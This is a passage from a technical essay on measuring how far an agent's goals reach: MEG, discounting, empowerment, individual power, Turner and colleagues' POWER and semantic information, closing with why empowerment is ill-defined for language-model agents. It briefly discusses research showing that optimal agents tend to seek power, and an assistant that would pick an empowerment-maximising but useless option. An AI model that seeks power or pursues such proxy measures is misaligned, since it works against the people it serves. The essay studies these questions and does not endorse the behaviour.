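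5. Mark the combinations where the difference exceeds a chosen threshold.

The quantity on the map is

R(d,τ) = p(effort | do(disturb at d, τ)) − p(effort | do(nothing))

With invented numbers, the map for a dog might look like this.

| Where the food will run out | Now | In an hour | Next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same room | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 |
| In the next street | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 |
| In the next town | 0 | 0 | 0 |

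With a threshold of 0.25, the dog's cone reaches the next street for the present but only the same room for an hour ahead. The map also works for successful regulators, such as a flood engineer who opens a sluice if someone raises the river, whereas transfer entropy fails to detect them.

The experimenter has to work out which variable the agent is correcting. A thermostat turns on the heater when the street gets colder, but only because the street cools the room. If someone keeps the room at 20 degrees by other means while the street cools, the heater stays off, which shows that the street's temperature is outside the thermostat's cone. The same check applies to future events. If a squirrel buries nuts because it prefers them buried, a threat to its winter food won't change its behaviour unless the threat also affects whether the nuts are buried.

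Slow corrections are another difficulty. Pio-Lopez and colleagues also observed 181 real flatworms that had regenerated without heads after a drug treatment, a condition that researchers had assumed was final. More than four weeks after the original cut, 22% began to change shape with no further intervention. Most of these regained a normal head, and some started changing as late as week 18. An experimenter who stopped after a month would have recorded no correction. Rare corrections are also easy to miss. An agent that responds to a disturbance one time in twenty has a 36% chance of showing no response in twenty trials.

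### Scoring goals by how well they predict behaviour

The map requires the researcher to recognise a correction. A more formal approach is to ask which goals help predict what an agent does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how well one can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal.

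They express the goal as a utility function U, which gives every outcome a score. An agent may pursue a goal badly, so for each average score that is possible, they find the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision, these policies choose option d in situation s with a probability proportional to

e^(β × expected utility of d in s)

The number β represents competence. At 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the agent almost always picks the best option. MEG uses the β that best predicts the agent's actual behaviour and compares the prediction with random guessing:

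MEG = max over β of the average of [log₂ π_β(d|s) − log₂(1/number of options)]

If there are several decisions, one adds up the terms for all of them before taking the maximum.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse finds cheese to its left or right with equal probability and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives "towards" a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or −0.722. Random guessing gives −1. The mouse's MEG for cheese is the difference, 0.278 bits, or 0.19 in the natural logarithms that the paper uses.

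| Mouse | MEG for cheese, in bits |
|---|---|
| Goes towards the cheese every time | 1 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.278 |
| Chooses at random | 0 |
| Goes away from it every time | 1 |

The last mouse scores 1 bit because avoiding cheese is as predictable as seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign to distinguish the two. They also prove that MEG is 0 for anything the agent can't affect.

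If the goal is unknown, one can choose a target variable and take the highest MEG across all utility functions defined on it. One could therefore also look for a cone by choosing targets further and further away in space or time and finding where the score reaches zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the decision and a distant target are independent given some variables in between, the score for the distant target can't exceed the score for those variables. In their example, an agent that pursues goals for next week must also show some goal-directedness towards tomorrow. Along a chain of such variables, the score never rises with distance, and the edge of the cone is the last variable with a score above zero.

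That edge could be much too far out, because MEG can score a side effect as highly as a goal. Suppose the dog from the first section finds a sausage on its left or right, always with a candle beside it, and lunges towards the sausage 80% of the time. Each lunge towards the sausage starts a fire. The hypothesis that the dog wants sausages and the hypothesis that it wants fires both score 0.278 bits. The remedy is again to intervene. If someone places the candle on the left or right at random, regardless of where the sausage is, the dog lunges towards the candle only half the time, and the score for fires drops to 0.

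MEG can also make a goal look smaller than it is. In a simulated grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four. Optimal agents then had a lower MEG for the true goal, since hitting a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agents always went to the nearest target squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted their behaviour well.

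The target mustn't include the agent's own actions. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation has the maximum MEG for its own actions, just as an agent whose sensor records its own actions has high empowerment everywhere. Calculating MEG also requires being able to run different policies in the environment, and the calculation may take too much computation outside small environments.

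### Inferring a time horizon from choices

The time axis alone can be estimated from how an agent trades off rewards at different dates. If the agent discounts the future by a constant factor γ per step, a reward r that arrives after τ steps is worth γ^τ r now. Suppose a person values each dollar equally and is indifferent between 100 dollars today and 150 dollars in ten years. Then γ¹⁰ = 100/150, so γ is about 0.96 per year, and the value of a reward halves about every 17 years of delay. This half-life is a possible measure of how far the person's concern extends in time, although the value never reaches zero.

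A planning horizon differs from discounting because an agent with a horizon of four steps gives no weight to step five. Suppose an animal can walk two steps to a treat worth 1 or six steps in the other direction to a treat worth 5. An animal that plans four steps ahead will choose the small treat. So will one that plans six steps ahead with a γ of 0.5, because it values the small treat at 0.25 and the large one at 0.08. Raising the large treat's worth to 50 distinguishes the two animals. The animal that discounts now values the large treat at 0.78 and switches to it, while the animal with the short horizon still chooses the small one.

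These inferences depend on knowing what the agent values and believes. A person who doesn't discount at all, but thinks a promise of money has a 4% chance of falling through each year, will make the same choices as the person with a γ of 0.96. Someone might also discount their own income steeply and a grandchild's education hardly at all, so no single rate would describe them. Changing the rewards can also make a planner with a short horizon choose exactly as one with a long horizon would, as the ten-step planner in the discussion of active inference showed.

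The "time horizon" often reported for AI systems is the highest task difficulty at which a system still succeeds about half the time, usually expressed as the time the task takes a skilled person. This differs from a cognitive light cone because a system could complete a task that takes a person a week without caring what happens a week from now. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the time horizon tracks agency without a definition of a goal, and calls for definitions precise enough to measure an AI system's goals and beliefs.

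### Why the same behaviour fits many cones

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because a goal can always be specified more finely. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat now or save the cheese for later. "Enough food all winter" gives a much larger cone than "cheese here and now." Further experiments can rule out some of the candidate goals, but there are always finer ones to test.

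Another reason is that the researcher has to list the candidate goals in advance. If a goal is any set of acceptable states, a world with only five on-or-off variables has 32 states and therefore 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible goals. MEG partly avoids this by searching through a whole class of utility functions, but someone still has to choose the variables. If a dog cares about its owner's mood and the researcher only tracks food, the dog may seem to have hardly any goals. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and say a low score is a lack of evidence for goals rather than evidence that there are none.

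The cognitive light cone is harder to compute when other agents are involved. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for cheese, one of which may bluff by walking away from it. Predicting either mouse requires a model of what it expects the other to do, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

Examining an agent's internals may not reveal its goals either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence that goals can't be read from a system's internals, because they tested only raw weights and simple tasks, and they acknowledge that the classifier may have caused the failure.

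*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) proves that no system can determine the full observational capabilities of another system from outside. For non-quantum systems, this follows from an older theorem by Edward Moore that no finite series of tests can establish everything a black box does. For example, a thermostat could have a hidden rule that makes it phone the fire brigade at 90 degrees, and testing it up to 40 degrees would not reveal that rule. A cone inferred from tests can therefore miss goals that the tests never triggered. The same limit applies to every experiment on a system whose workings are unknown, and it doesn't prevent useful estimates.

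Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Levin and Resnik also say that detecting agency depends on the observer, so the two sides partly agree. A cone that depends on a list of variables is still useful if everyone uses the same list, because two researchers who disturb the same things at the same distances should get similar maps.

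With such a map, it is hardest to tell whether an agent doesn't care about something or can't affect it. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse in a maze where every path leads to a black hole. Its behaviour can't show whether it wants to reach the black hole, because wandering at random would also take it there. A dog that does nothing about an empty bowl in the next town may not care about the bowl, may not know about it, or may have no way to fill it. A map of corrections therefore covers only the part of an agent's goals that it can influence and knows it can influence.

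One response, which Rajcic and Søgaard credit to Tom Everitt and colleagues, is to first measure what an agent can do, and then how much of that ability it uses for a given goal. For the dog, an experimenter could install a lever that fills the distant bowl and train the dog until it clearly understands what the lever does. If the dog then ignores the lever whenever the bowl is empty, indifference becomes the better explanation. An experimenter has no comparable lever for testing a person's concern about the next century.

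## The difference between what an agent can affect and what it aims at

One way to distinguish indifference from powerlessness is to draw two cones for each agent, as *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* does (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022, co-written by Levin). The physical light cone contains the states an agent could reach from its present one under the laws of physics. The care light cone contains the states the agent cares about, in the practical sense that it will spend energy on them. The paper calls the edge of the care cone a "second-order boundary" because it marks the scale of the agent's possible goals, while a first-order boundary marks what the agent can sense and affect.

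Physics determines the shape of the physical cone, but the care cone need not be cone-shaped, because it can have gaps and include places the agent will never reach.

Each cone can extend far beyond the other. A gardener who plants a foreign shrub to fill a gap in a hedge may start an invasion that changes forests for centuries. The gardener's physical cone includes those forests, but the care cone may end at the hedge. Doctor and colleagues illustrate wide goals with little influence using the bodhisattva vow, in which a Buddhist promises to help all living beings throughout space and time. They draw someone who has just taken the vow as a small physical cone inside an infinite sphere of care.

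The vow also raises a problem for the care cone. Doctor and colleagues accept that the person's life will in many ways go on as before. An experimenter who mapped which disturbances the person corrects would therefore get much the same map the day before and the day after the vow, even though the vow changes the cone from finite to infinite. A promise is some evidence of a goal, but if a promise alone can make the cone infinite, the cone no longer shows what the agent spends energy on.

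### Individual power

Doctor and colleagues give no formula for either cone. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) give a formula that involves both influence and goals. They want AI assistants to increase people's power without guessing what anyone wants, so they need a measure of power that covers many possible goals.

They treat a goal as a set of states in which it counts as attained. For each candidate goal g, they define a person's capability c_g in state s:

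- c_g(s) = 1 if g already holds in s
- c_g(s) = 0 if the world has reached a final state without g
- otherwise, c_g(s) = γ × the average of c_g over the possible next states

The average is calculated as if the person were pursuing g. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so c_g is the probability of attaining g, reduced a little for every step taken to get there. If someone has a 0.8 probability of succeeding after exactly three steps and otherwise fails, and γ is 0.95, then c_g is 0.8 × 0.95³, or about 0.69.

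Individual power, written W here, combines the capabilities for all the candidate goals:

W = log₂ Σ_g c_g^ζ

Someone who can attain any of eight goals immediately and with certainty has 3 bits. The exponent ζ sets how much the measure favours reliability. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes. With ζ = 1, both choices give 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the certain outcomes still give 1 bit, but the coin tosses give log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

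Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. For example, adding an unattainable goal must not change a person's power, and their power in two unrelated situations must add up. The axioms require ζ to be above 1, and the main argument for setting it to 2 is symmetry. With ζ at 2 and eight goals, full control gives 3 bits, an outcome that never varies gives 0, and an outcome that chance picks evenly, whatever the person does, gives −3.

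Capability also allows for human error. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is 20 times as likely to pick the item they want as each of the others. With 19 items, they get what they want 53% of the time and have 2.4 bits of individual power (with ζ = 2). With 100 items, they get it 17% of the time and have 1.5 bits. Empowerment would instead rise from 4.2 to 6.6 bits, because the maximum in its formula assumes that the person never picks the wrong item.

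### The chain from attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through goal revelation, I(G;ξ), which is the information that a trajectory ξ gives an observer about the goal G that the person was pursuing. With C for empowerment, the chain of bounds from the first section is

B ≤ I(G;ξ) ≤ I(A→ξ) ≤ C

Individual power cannot go at the bottom of the chain, because it can exceed empowerment. With the switch that fails one time in ten, a person can attain either "on" or "off" with probability 0.9. For ζ = 1, individual power is then log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, while empowerment is 0.531 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore convert individual power into a lower bound, B.

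The conversion imagines an observer who guesses the goal. Suppose there are N equally likely goals and no trajectory satisfies two of them. The observer names whichever goal the trajectory satisfied, and is right whenever the person succeeds. The observer's error rate is therefore at most P = 1 − 2^W/N. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty an error rate of P can leave:

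B = log₂ N − H(P) − P log₂(N − 1)

H(P) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong, and the last term is the uncertainty about which other goal is right if the guess is wrong. If P is above (N − 1)/N, the error rate of random guessing, B is 0. For the switch, N is 2 and P is 0.1, so B is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

The next step, from goal revelation to directed information, may seem to follow from the data processing inequality, because the goal reaches the world only through the person's actions. But the inequality doesn't apply when people react to events. Suppose a coin lands heads or tails whatever the person does, and the person then calls out whether they got the side they wanted. The coin alone reveals nothing about the goal, but anyone who hears the call and sees the coin can work the goal out. Goal and coin are thus dependent once the action is known, which the inequality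 doesn't allow. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead use a result that James Massey proved in 1990 for channels with feedback. It leads to

I(A→ξ) = I(G;ξ) + I(A→ξ | G)

The last term is influence that the goal doesn't explain, such as the effects of fidgeting or experimenting. It is 0 when an agent's goal and observations fully determine its actions.

The closed-loop version of empowerment is at the top of the chain. It is a maximum over all ways of behaving, computed over the whole trajectory. A large gap between it and directed information doesn't necessarily mean the agent is failing. An agent with eight equally likely goals needs at most 3 bits of influence to express them, however many bits the environment allows.

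For the unreliable switch, if both goals are equally likely and the person always presses the matching button, all four quantities are 0.531 bits.

### Eight goals and five interfaces

In other cases the quantities differ widely. Suppose a person in a corridor wants to enter one of eight rooms, each equally likely, and presses the button with that room's name. The table covers a single step, with ζ = 1 and no discounting. All figures except those in the last column are in bits.

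| Interface | Empowerment | Directed information | Goal revelation | Floor B | Goals attained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight working buttons | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Eight buttons, each opening a random wrong door one time in ten | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 90% |
| Eight buttons, each opening the next room's door | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Dead buttons and twenty light switches, which the person ignores | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
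| Dead buttons and twenty light switches, which the person sets at random | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The switches control coloured lights that are unrelated to any of the eight goals. The person can set all twenty at once, which gives 2²⁰ possible results and 20 bits of empowerment. If an AI assistant could keep only the buttons or only the switches working, and chose the option that gave the person more empowerment, it would choose the switches. The person could use the lights to signal which room they want, but this would raise goal revelation to 3 bits at most and would not move them out of the corridor.

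In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, the person can flip only one switch per step. With four goals, seven switches and three steps, the person's empowerment is 9 bits when measured over the switches and about 3.7 bits when measured over the working doors. The difference grows without limit as one adds switches or steps.

The buttons that open the next room's door have the same fault as the reversed light switch in the first section. Mutual information can't detect this fault, because its value doesn't depend on which outcome goes with which goal. Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan had pointed out a similar problem with assistive interfaces, where shuffling the keys doesn't change the mutual information between commands and results. Their solution assumes that people give noisier commands when an interface is unintuitive. Calculating individual power doesn't require this assumption,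 but it does require a correct model of which button the person will press. Someone who works out the wiring and presses the neighbouring button regains full power, and an assistant with an outdated model would miss this.

The floor B also requires that no trajectory satisfy two goals, and real goals often overlap. A walk to the shop can provide both milk and exercise. For overlapping goals, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove another lower bound from two averages. One is p, how often people attain the goal they are pursuing. The other is q, the share of all candidate goals that a trajectory satisfies, intended or not:

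I(G;ξ) ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

If people attain their goal 90% of the time and the average trajectory satisfies two of eight candidate goals, goal revelation is at least 1.37 bits. The bound is also positive if people attain their goals less often than chance, so a high value is good news only if they attain them more often than chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest computing the bound from the logs of a deployed AI system to monitor how much power its users retain. The logs would have to record what each user was trying to do, which ordinary logs often leave out.

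### How often the measures agree

The corridor was designed to separate the measures. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared them in simulations of 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a candidate goal. The average state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits.

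Since log₂ 5 is 2.32, an observer would still have been uncertain by about 1.82 bits. Of this, 1.69 bits came from ambiguity, in which different actions can lead to the same outcome, and 0.14 bits came from aliasing, in which different goals call for the same action.

Empowerment and goal revelation ranked pairs of states from the same environment in the same order about 88% of the time, and goal revelation and the floor did so about 81% of the time. But empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state best in only 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%.

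These figures are better than chance, since two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time. Many of the disagreements were also small. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. However, agreement fell as the number of goals and actions grew. Every outcome in these environments was something the person might want. A real house contains thousands of things that someone could rearrange but nobody cares about, so empowerment is probably a poorer guide there.

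### Averaging over reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, represent goals as reward functions, which give every state a number. They wanted to test the claim that highly capable agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals were, and for this they needed a definition of power. Theirs, which they write in capitals, is

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average over R of [V*_R(s) − R(s)]

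V*_R(s) is the maximum expected discounted reward an agent can collect from state s if its reward function is R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over its current state. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With k states to choose from, POWER is k/(k + 1).

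The eight working buttons therefore give a POWER of 8/9, or 0.889. The POWER of the twenty switches depends on the reward functions. It is higher than that of the buttons, at 0.999999, if every setting of the lights has its own random reward, but falls to 0.5 if rewards depend only on which room the person is in.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity, pointing out that some choice of rewards gives even a dead end the highest possible POWER. Their theorems therefore cover all the ways to shuffle a set of rewards among the states. They prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, a state with more options has higher POWER than a state with fewer in at least half of the shuffles where their POWER differs.

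One argument for preferring POWER to n-step empowerment is that empowerment counts only final states, so it misses control over what happens along the way. Empowerment also needs an arbitrary horizon. POWER replaces the horizon with a discount factor, γ, which someone still has to choose.

POWER also assumes that the agent acts optimally. By this measure, every lottery ticket buyer has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues find this odd and define a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows. For the buttons that open the next room's door, POWER is still 8/9, because an optimal agent would compensate for the wiring. The variant gives 4/9 for a person who trusts the labels, which is slightly worse than entering a room at random.

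### Information that a system needs in order to persist

Another approach considers a single goal, which the researcher need not infer: continuing to exist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for it to maintain itself. The measurement works as follows:

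1. Divide the world into a system and its environment, and choose a period of time.
2. Choose a measure of how well the system persists. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the entropy of the system's state with a minus sign, because a living thing has to stay within a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its parts.
3. Scramble the initial correlation between system and environment, leaving each otherwise unchanged.
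4. Compare how well the system persists with and without the scrambling. The difference is the value of the information.
5. Repeat with partial scramblings to find the smallest amount of information that keeps persistence at its original level. That amount is the semantic information.

Swapping rocks between fields doesn't make them more likely to crumble within a year, so what a rock's state reveals about its field has almost no value. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean will be much the same an hour later. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter may starve if it is moved to a different forest, so its memory of the hiding places has a high value.

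To show why step 5 is necessary, Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that knows which of two places contains food and also has 1,000 bits of information that make no difference to its survival. Only 1 of the 1,001 bits is semantic. The other 1,000 are like the twenty light switches, except that the information flows from the world to the agent, not the other way around.

The value can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it would do better without the information.

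One could turn this into a distance by scrambling only what the bird knows about food more than one kilometre away, then two kilometres, and so on. The result would show how far the bird's knowledge needs to reach. That distance could still be much smaller than the bird's care cone. For example, a person saving for grandchildren may know a lot about school fees in another country, but scrambling that knowledge wouldn't shorten the person's life, so none of it counts as semantic information.

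Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the researcher chooses the measure of persistence. They argue that this is less arbitrary than choosing a utility function, because it applies to any physical system and because an agent almost always has to exist to achieve anything else. This is a reasonable defence of persistence as a minimum goal, but a measure of persistence can't distinguish between two agents that persist equally well and want different things.

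### Possible goals and the goals an agent has

The measures differ most in what they assume about goals.

| Measure | Goals | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | None; every distinguishable outcome counts | Whatever transmits the most information |
| Individual power | A list of candidate goals with equal weights | A model of the person, including mistakes |
| Goal revelation | A list of candidate goals with a probability for each | The person's actual or modelled behaviour |
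| POWER | A probability distribution over reward functions | Optimal for each reward function |
| Semantic information | Continued existence | The system's actual behaviour |

The way a researcher lists goals can distort the result. Suppose the list contains "drink tea" and "pay the school fees". Someone who can do only one of these has 0 bits of individual power, whichever it is. If the researcher splits "drink tea" into twenty goals, one for each blend, a person who can make any blend but can't pay the fees has 4.3 bits, while a person who can pay the fees but can't make tea still has 0. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But then every setting of the twenty light switches is a goal too, and a person who controls them again has 20 bits.

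None of these measures gives the size of an agent's goals. Distance in time affects individual power only through γ, which lowers the capability of more distant goals. If γ is 0.97 per year, a goal that the person is certain to attain in 30 years has a capability of 0.40. This may be sensible for measuring someone's present power, but a cognitive light cone gets larger as goals become more distant.

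Individual power and POWER also ignore which goals the agent has. Two people with the same skills and resources have the same individual power even if one wants only to go to bed and the other wants to end malaria. Heitzig and Potham intend this, because they think human goals change and behaviour doesn't identify them reliably. An assistant that protects people's ability to attain many goals doesn't need to know which ones they have.

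Goal revelation is the measure closest to an agent's goals, because G is the goal the person is pursuing. If a researcher assigned a size to every candidate goal, inferring the goal from behaviour would also give an estimate of its size. One bit could be enough to tell whether the goal is one of four household goals or one of four lifelong ones. But aliasing limits what can be inferred from behaviour. A person who has taken the bodhisattva vow and a neighbour who is simply kind might do the same things all year, and an observer could not tell from that year an infinite care cone from one that extends no further than the garden.

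## Why empowerment is ill-defined for language-model agents

Empowerment ignores goals, so it avoids the difficulty of inferring them from behaviour. But its formula requires a set of actions, a set of states, a step length, a maximum over ways of acting, and a channel with fixed probabilities. The designer of a robot in a maze can write down all five. A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop, writing text, calling tools such as a web browser or a command line, and reading the results. Someone has to choose each of the five for such an agent, and reasonable choices give results that differ by a factor of thousands.

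Salge and colleagues anticipated part of this problem when they wrote that an AI without a robot body needs a clear interface with its world before anyone can compute its empowerment. Abel and colleagues start from such an interface, which consists of a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations, but their framework doesn't determine where the interface should be.

### Text as an action

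*Klear-AgentForge* (2025), a recipe for training language-model agents, defines the set of actions as every sequence of tokens together with every available tool call. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000¹⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so choosing one text carries up to 100 × log₂ 100,000, or about 1,661 bits.

How many of these bits count as empowerment depends on where we measure the agent's effects. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) defines the state as the transcript, which contains the prompt and all tool calls and results so far, with each new action and observation added to the end. If the sensor reads this state, every text the agent could write produces a different reading. An agent whose tools are all disconnected then has the same empowerment over its next 100 tokens as an agent that runs a power station, 1,661 bits. Whenever a sensor records the agent's own actions, empowerment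 is the same in every state.

*AgentRL* (2025) splits the state into the transcript and the state of the environment, so a researcher could leave the transcript out of the sensor. But computers keep copies of text in many other places, such as command logs in a file system and messages in an inbox. If the agent can save a 100-token note in a file that nobody ever opens, its empowerment over the file system is again at least 1,661 bits.

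Counting texts with the same meaning as one action would require a researcher to decide which texts are equivalent, and the measured empowerment would depend on that decision. The formula already merges actions with identical consequences, so two commands that delete the same folder count as one if the sensor reads only which files exist. But two wordings of the same email leave different words in the inbox, so the formula treats them as different actions unless someone declares them equivalent. Suppose an agent can answer an invitation with any of 1,000 sentences. Its empowerment is 9.97 bits if every wording counts, 1 bit if only accepting or declining counts, and 2 bits if the researcher also separates friendly replies from curt ones.

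Software can group texts by meaning, but its groupings often differ from those of human readers. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested the usual tools on answers to factual questions. Entailment models, which predict whether one sentence implies another, gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. They would therefore overstate the number of distinct actions. A sentence encoder, which turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, would understate it, because it gave a similarity of 0.91 to pairs of answers that contradicted each other. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs of answers that an entailment model had merged and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong.

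Hoche and colleagues trained a better tool for checking whether two texts give the same answer to a particular question. But many of an agent's texts don't answer a question, and two texts can be equivalent in some situations but not others. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) gives the example of "bank", which one can replace with "financial institute" when somebody is withdrawing money but not when somebody is standing by a river.

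Even with an agreed rule for when two texts mean the same thing, nobody knows how many meanings there are. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compares this to estimating how many species live in a forest from a small sample of animals. One standard estimate is kn/(n − f), where n is the number of sampled texts, k is the number of meanings found and f is the number of meanings found only once. If ten texts contain five meanings, three of them found once, the estimate is 50/7, or about seven. If all ten texts mean different things, as ten long emails probably would, the formula divides by zero and another method is needed. These estimates also cover only what the model tends to write in response to one prompt, whereas empowerment depends on everything it could write.

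### Which variables belong to the state

Suppose an agent can either send a person one email of 100 tokens or do nothing. The table gives the agent's empowerment for four choices of sensor.

| What the sensor reads | Empowerment, in bits |
|---|---|
| Whether a new message has arrived | 1 |
| Which of eight folders the mail program puts it in, if any | 3.17 |
| The words of the message | 1,661 |
| Whether the person agrees to a meeting | 0.531 |

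The folder figure is correct if the right words can get the message into any of the eight folders. The last figure is correct if the most persuasive option makes agreement 90% likely and the least persuasive makes it 10% likely. Most people would probably care most about the meeting, which has the lowest score.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) defines empowerment over the hidden state of the environment instead of the text the agent reads, so that two descriptions of the same situation don't count as two outcomes. This works for a puzzle whose designer knows the hidden state, but a person's inbox has no designer to specify whether its state includes the order of the messages, the drafts or what the person remembers of them.

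The boundary between agent and environment is also unclear. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) asks whether a Wikipedia database is part of an agent's memory or part of its surroundings, and whether running code to check an answer is a thought or an action. It suggests deciding partly by how much control the agent has. Online Wikipedia is external because others can change it, while an offline copy that only the agent can write to is internal memory.

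That rule is sensible for designing software, but it interferes with measuring influence. Under that rule, an agent that shut everyone else out of a shared database would make the database part of itself, so its measured empowerment over its environment could fall. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) goes further and defines the environment as something the agent cannot modify. Taken literally, this definition would make every agent's empowerment over its environment zero.

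### The length of a step

In *Turn-PPO* (2025), which compares ways of training agents over many turns, a step can be a single token. While the model is writing, each step adds one token to the state, but a tool's reply adds a whole block of text at once. *Let It Flow* (2025) instead uses chunks of text as steps, each usually ending in a tool call, because the vast majority of tokens have no external effect. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same run in both turns and tokens.

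*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a bug-fixing setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, or roughly 2,000 tokens per turn. In such a run, a horizon of ten steps could mean, for example, ten tokens or ten turns (roughly 20,000 tokens).

| Step | What ten steps cover |
|---|---|
| Token | Part of a sentence |
| Turn | About 20,000 tokens, or a sixth of the task |
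| Session | Ten complete tasks |

If a step is a token, ten-step empowerment over the files is zero unless the agent can complete a tool call within ten tokens. If a step is a tool call, ten steps may take ten messages, or two if the agent makes five calls in each. None of these units takes a fixed amount of time, since one tool call may return in a fraction of a second and the next may run tests for an hour. Even tokens aren't comparable between models, because models split the same text differently.

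The step also affects how often the agent can observe its environment before acting. The original definition fixes all the actions in advance. This does no harm within a message, because nothing new arrives while the model is writing. Over 64 turns, however, the agent would have to write 64 messages without reading any replies, and so edit files it had never opened. The version with feedback fixes this but replaces the single final observation with a sequence of observations, and someone still has to decide which ones to include.

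### What a model could write and what it would write

Unless the software that runs it rules out unlikely tokens, a language model gives every token some probability and could therefore write any text. The maximum in the formula includes all these texts, however improbable. A 100-token text can contain almost any password, so if an agent can type into the login page of a locked server, its empowerment includes everything the right password would unlock, even if the agent has no way to find the password. POWER similarly counts the prize from a winning lottery ticket, even if the agent has no way to know which ticket to buy.

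Two agents with the same vocabulary and tools therefore have the same capacity in the same environment, even if one runs on a 2019 model that can barely finish a paragraph and the other on the best model of 2026. Capacity measures what the tools and permissions allow, which is useful for deciding which permissions to grant, but it measures little about the trained model itself. Capacity leaves out the model, even though an agent's behaviour depends on both the model and the interface that organises its tools and observations, as *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out.

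A trained model would write a far narrower range of texts than free choice allows. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures this with a branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same average uncertainty as the model's real choices. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions, it was 1.28 on science and technology questions. At that rate, 100 tokens carry 100 × log₂ 1.28, or about 36 bits, compared with 1,661 for free choice. Thirty-six bits correspond to tens of billions of equally likely texts, many of which would differ only in wording.

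A model's branching factor isn't fixed. Yang and colleagues found that it tends to fall as a text gets longer, and that unexpected feedback from the environment raises it. Across the tasks they studied, tuning a model to be a helpful assistant typically cut its branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its previous value, and at the very beginning of a reply the cut could be from 12 to 1.2. A user's settings also affect it. If the user makes the model always pick the most likely token, the branching factor is 1 and the text carries 0 bits.

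Effective empowerment, which follows the model's own policy, can't exceed the information in the text, so at the measured rate it would be at most about 36 bits per 100 tokens. If the model always picks the most likely token, effective empowerment is zero in any state that includes everything the model reads, even if the agent is deleting a company's records. The footballer in front of the open goal had zero effective empowerment for the same reason.

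One compromise is to maximise only over what the model would write in response to some prompt. This would separate weak models from strong ones, but the measured empowerment would depend on which prompts are allowed. For example, a prompt that contains the server's password gives even a weak model access to the server.

### A channel that doesn't stay the same

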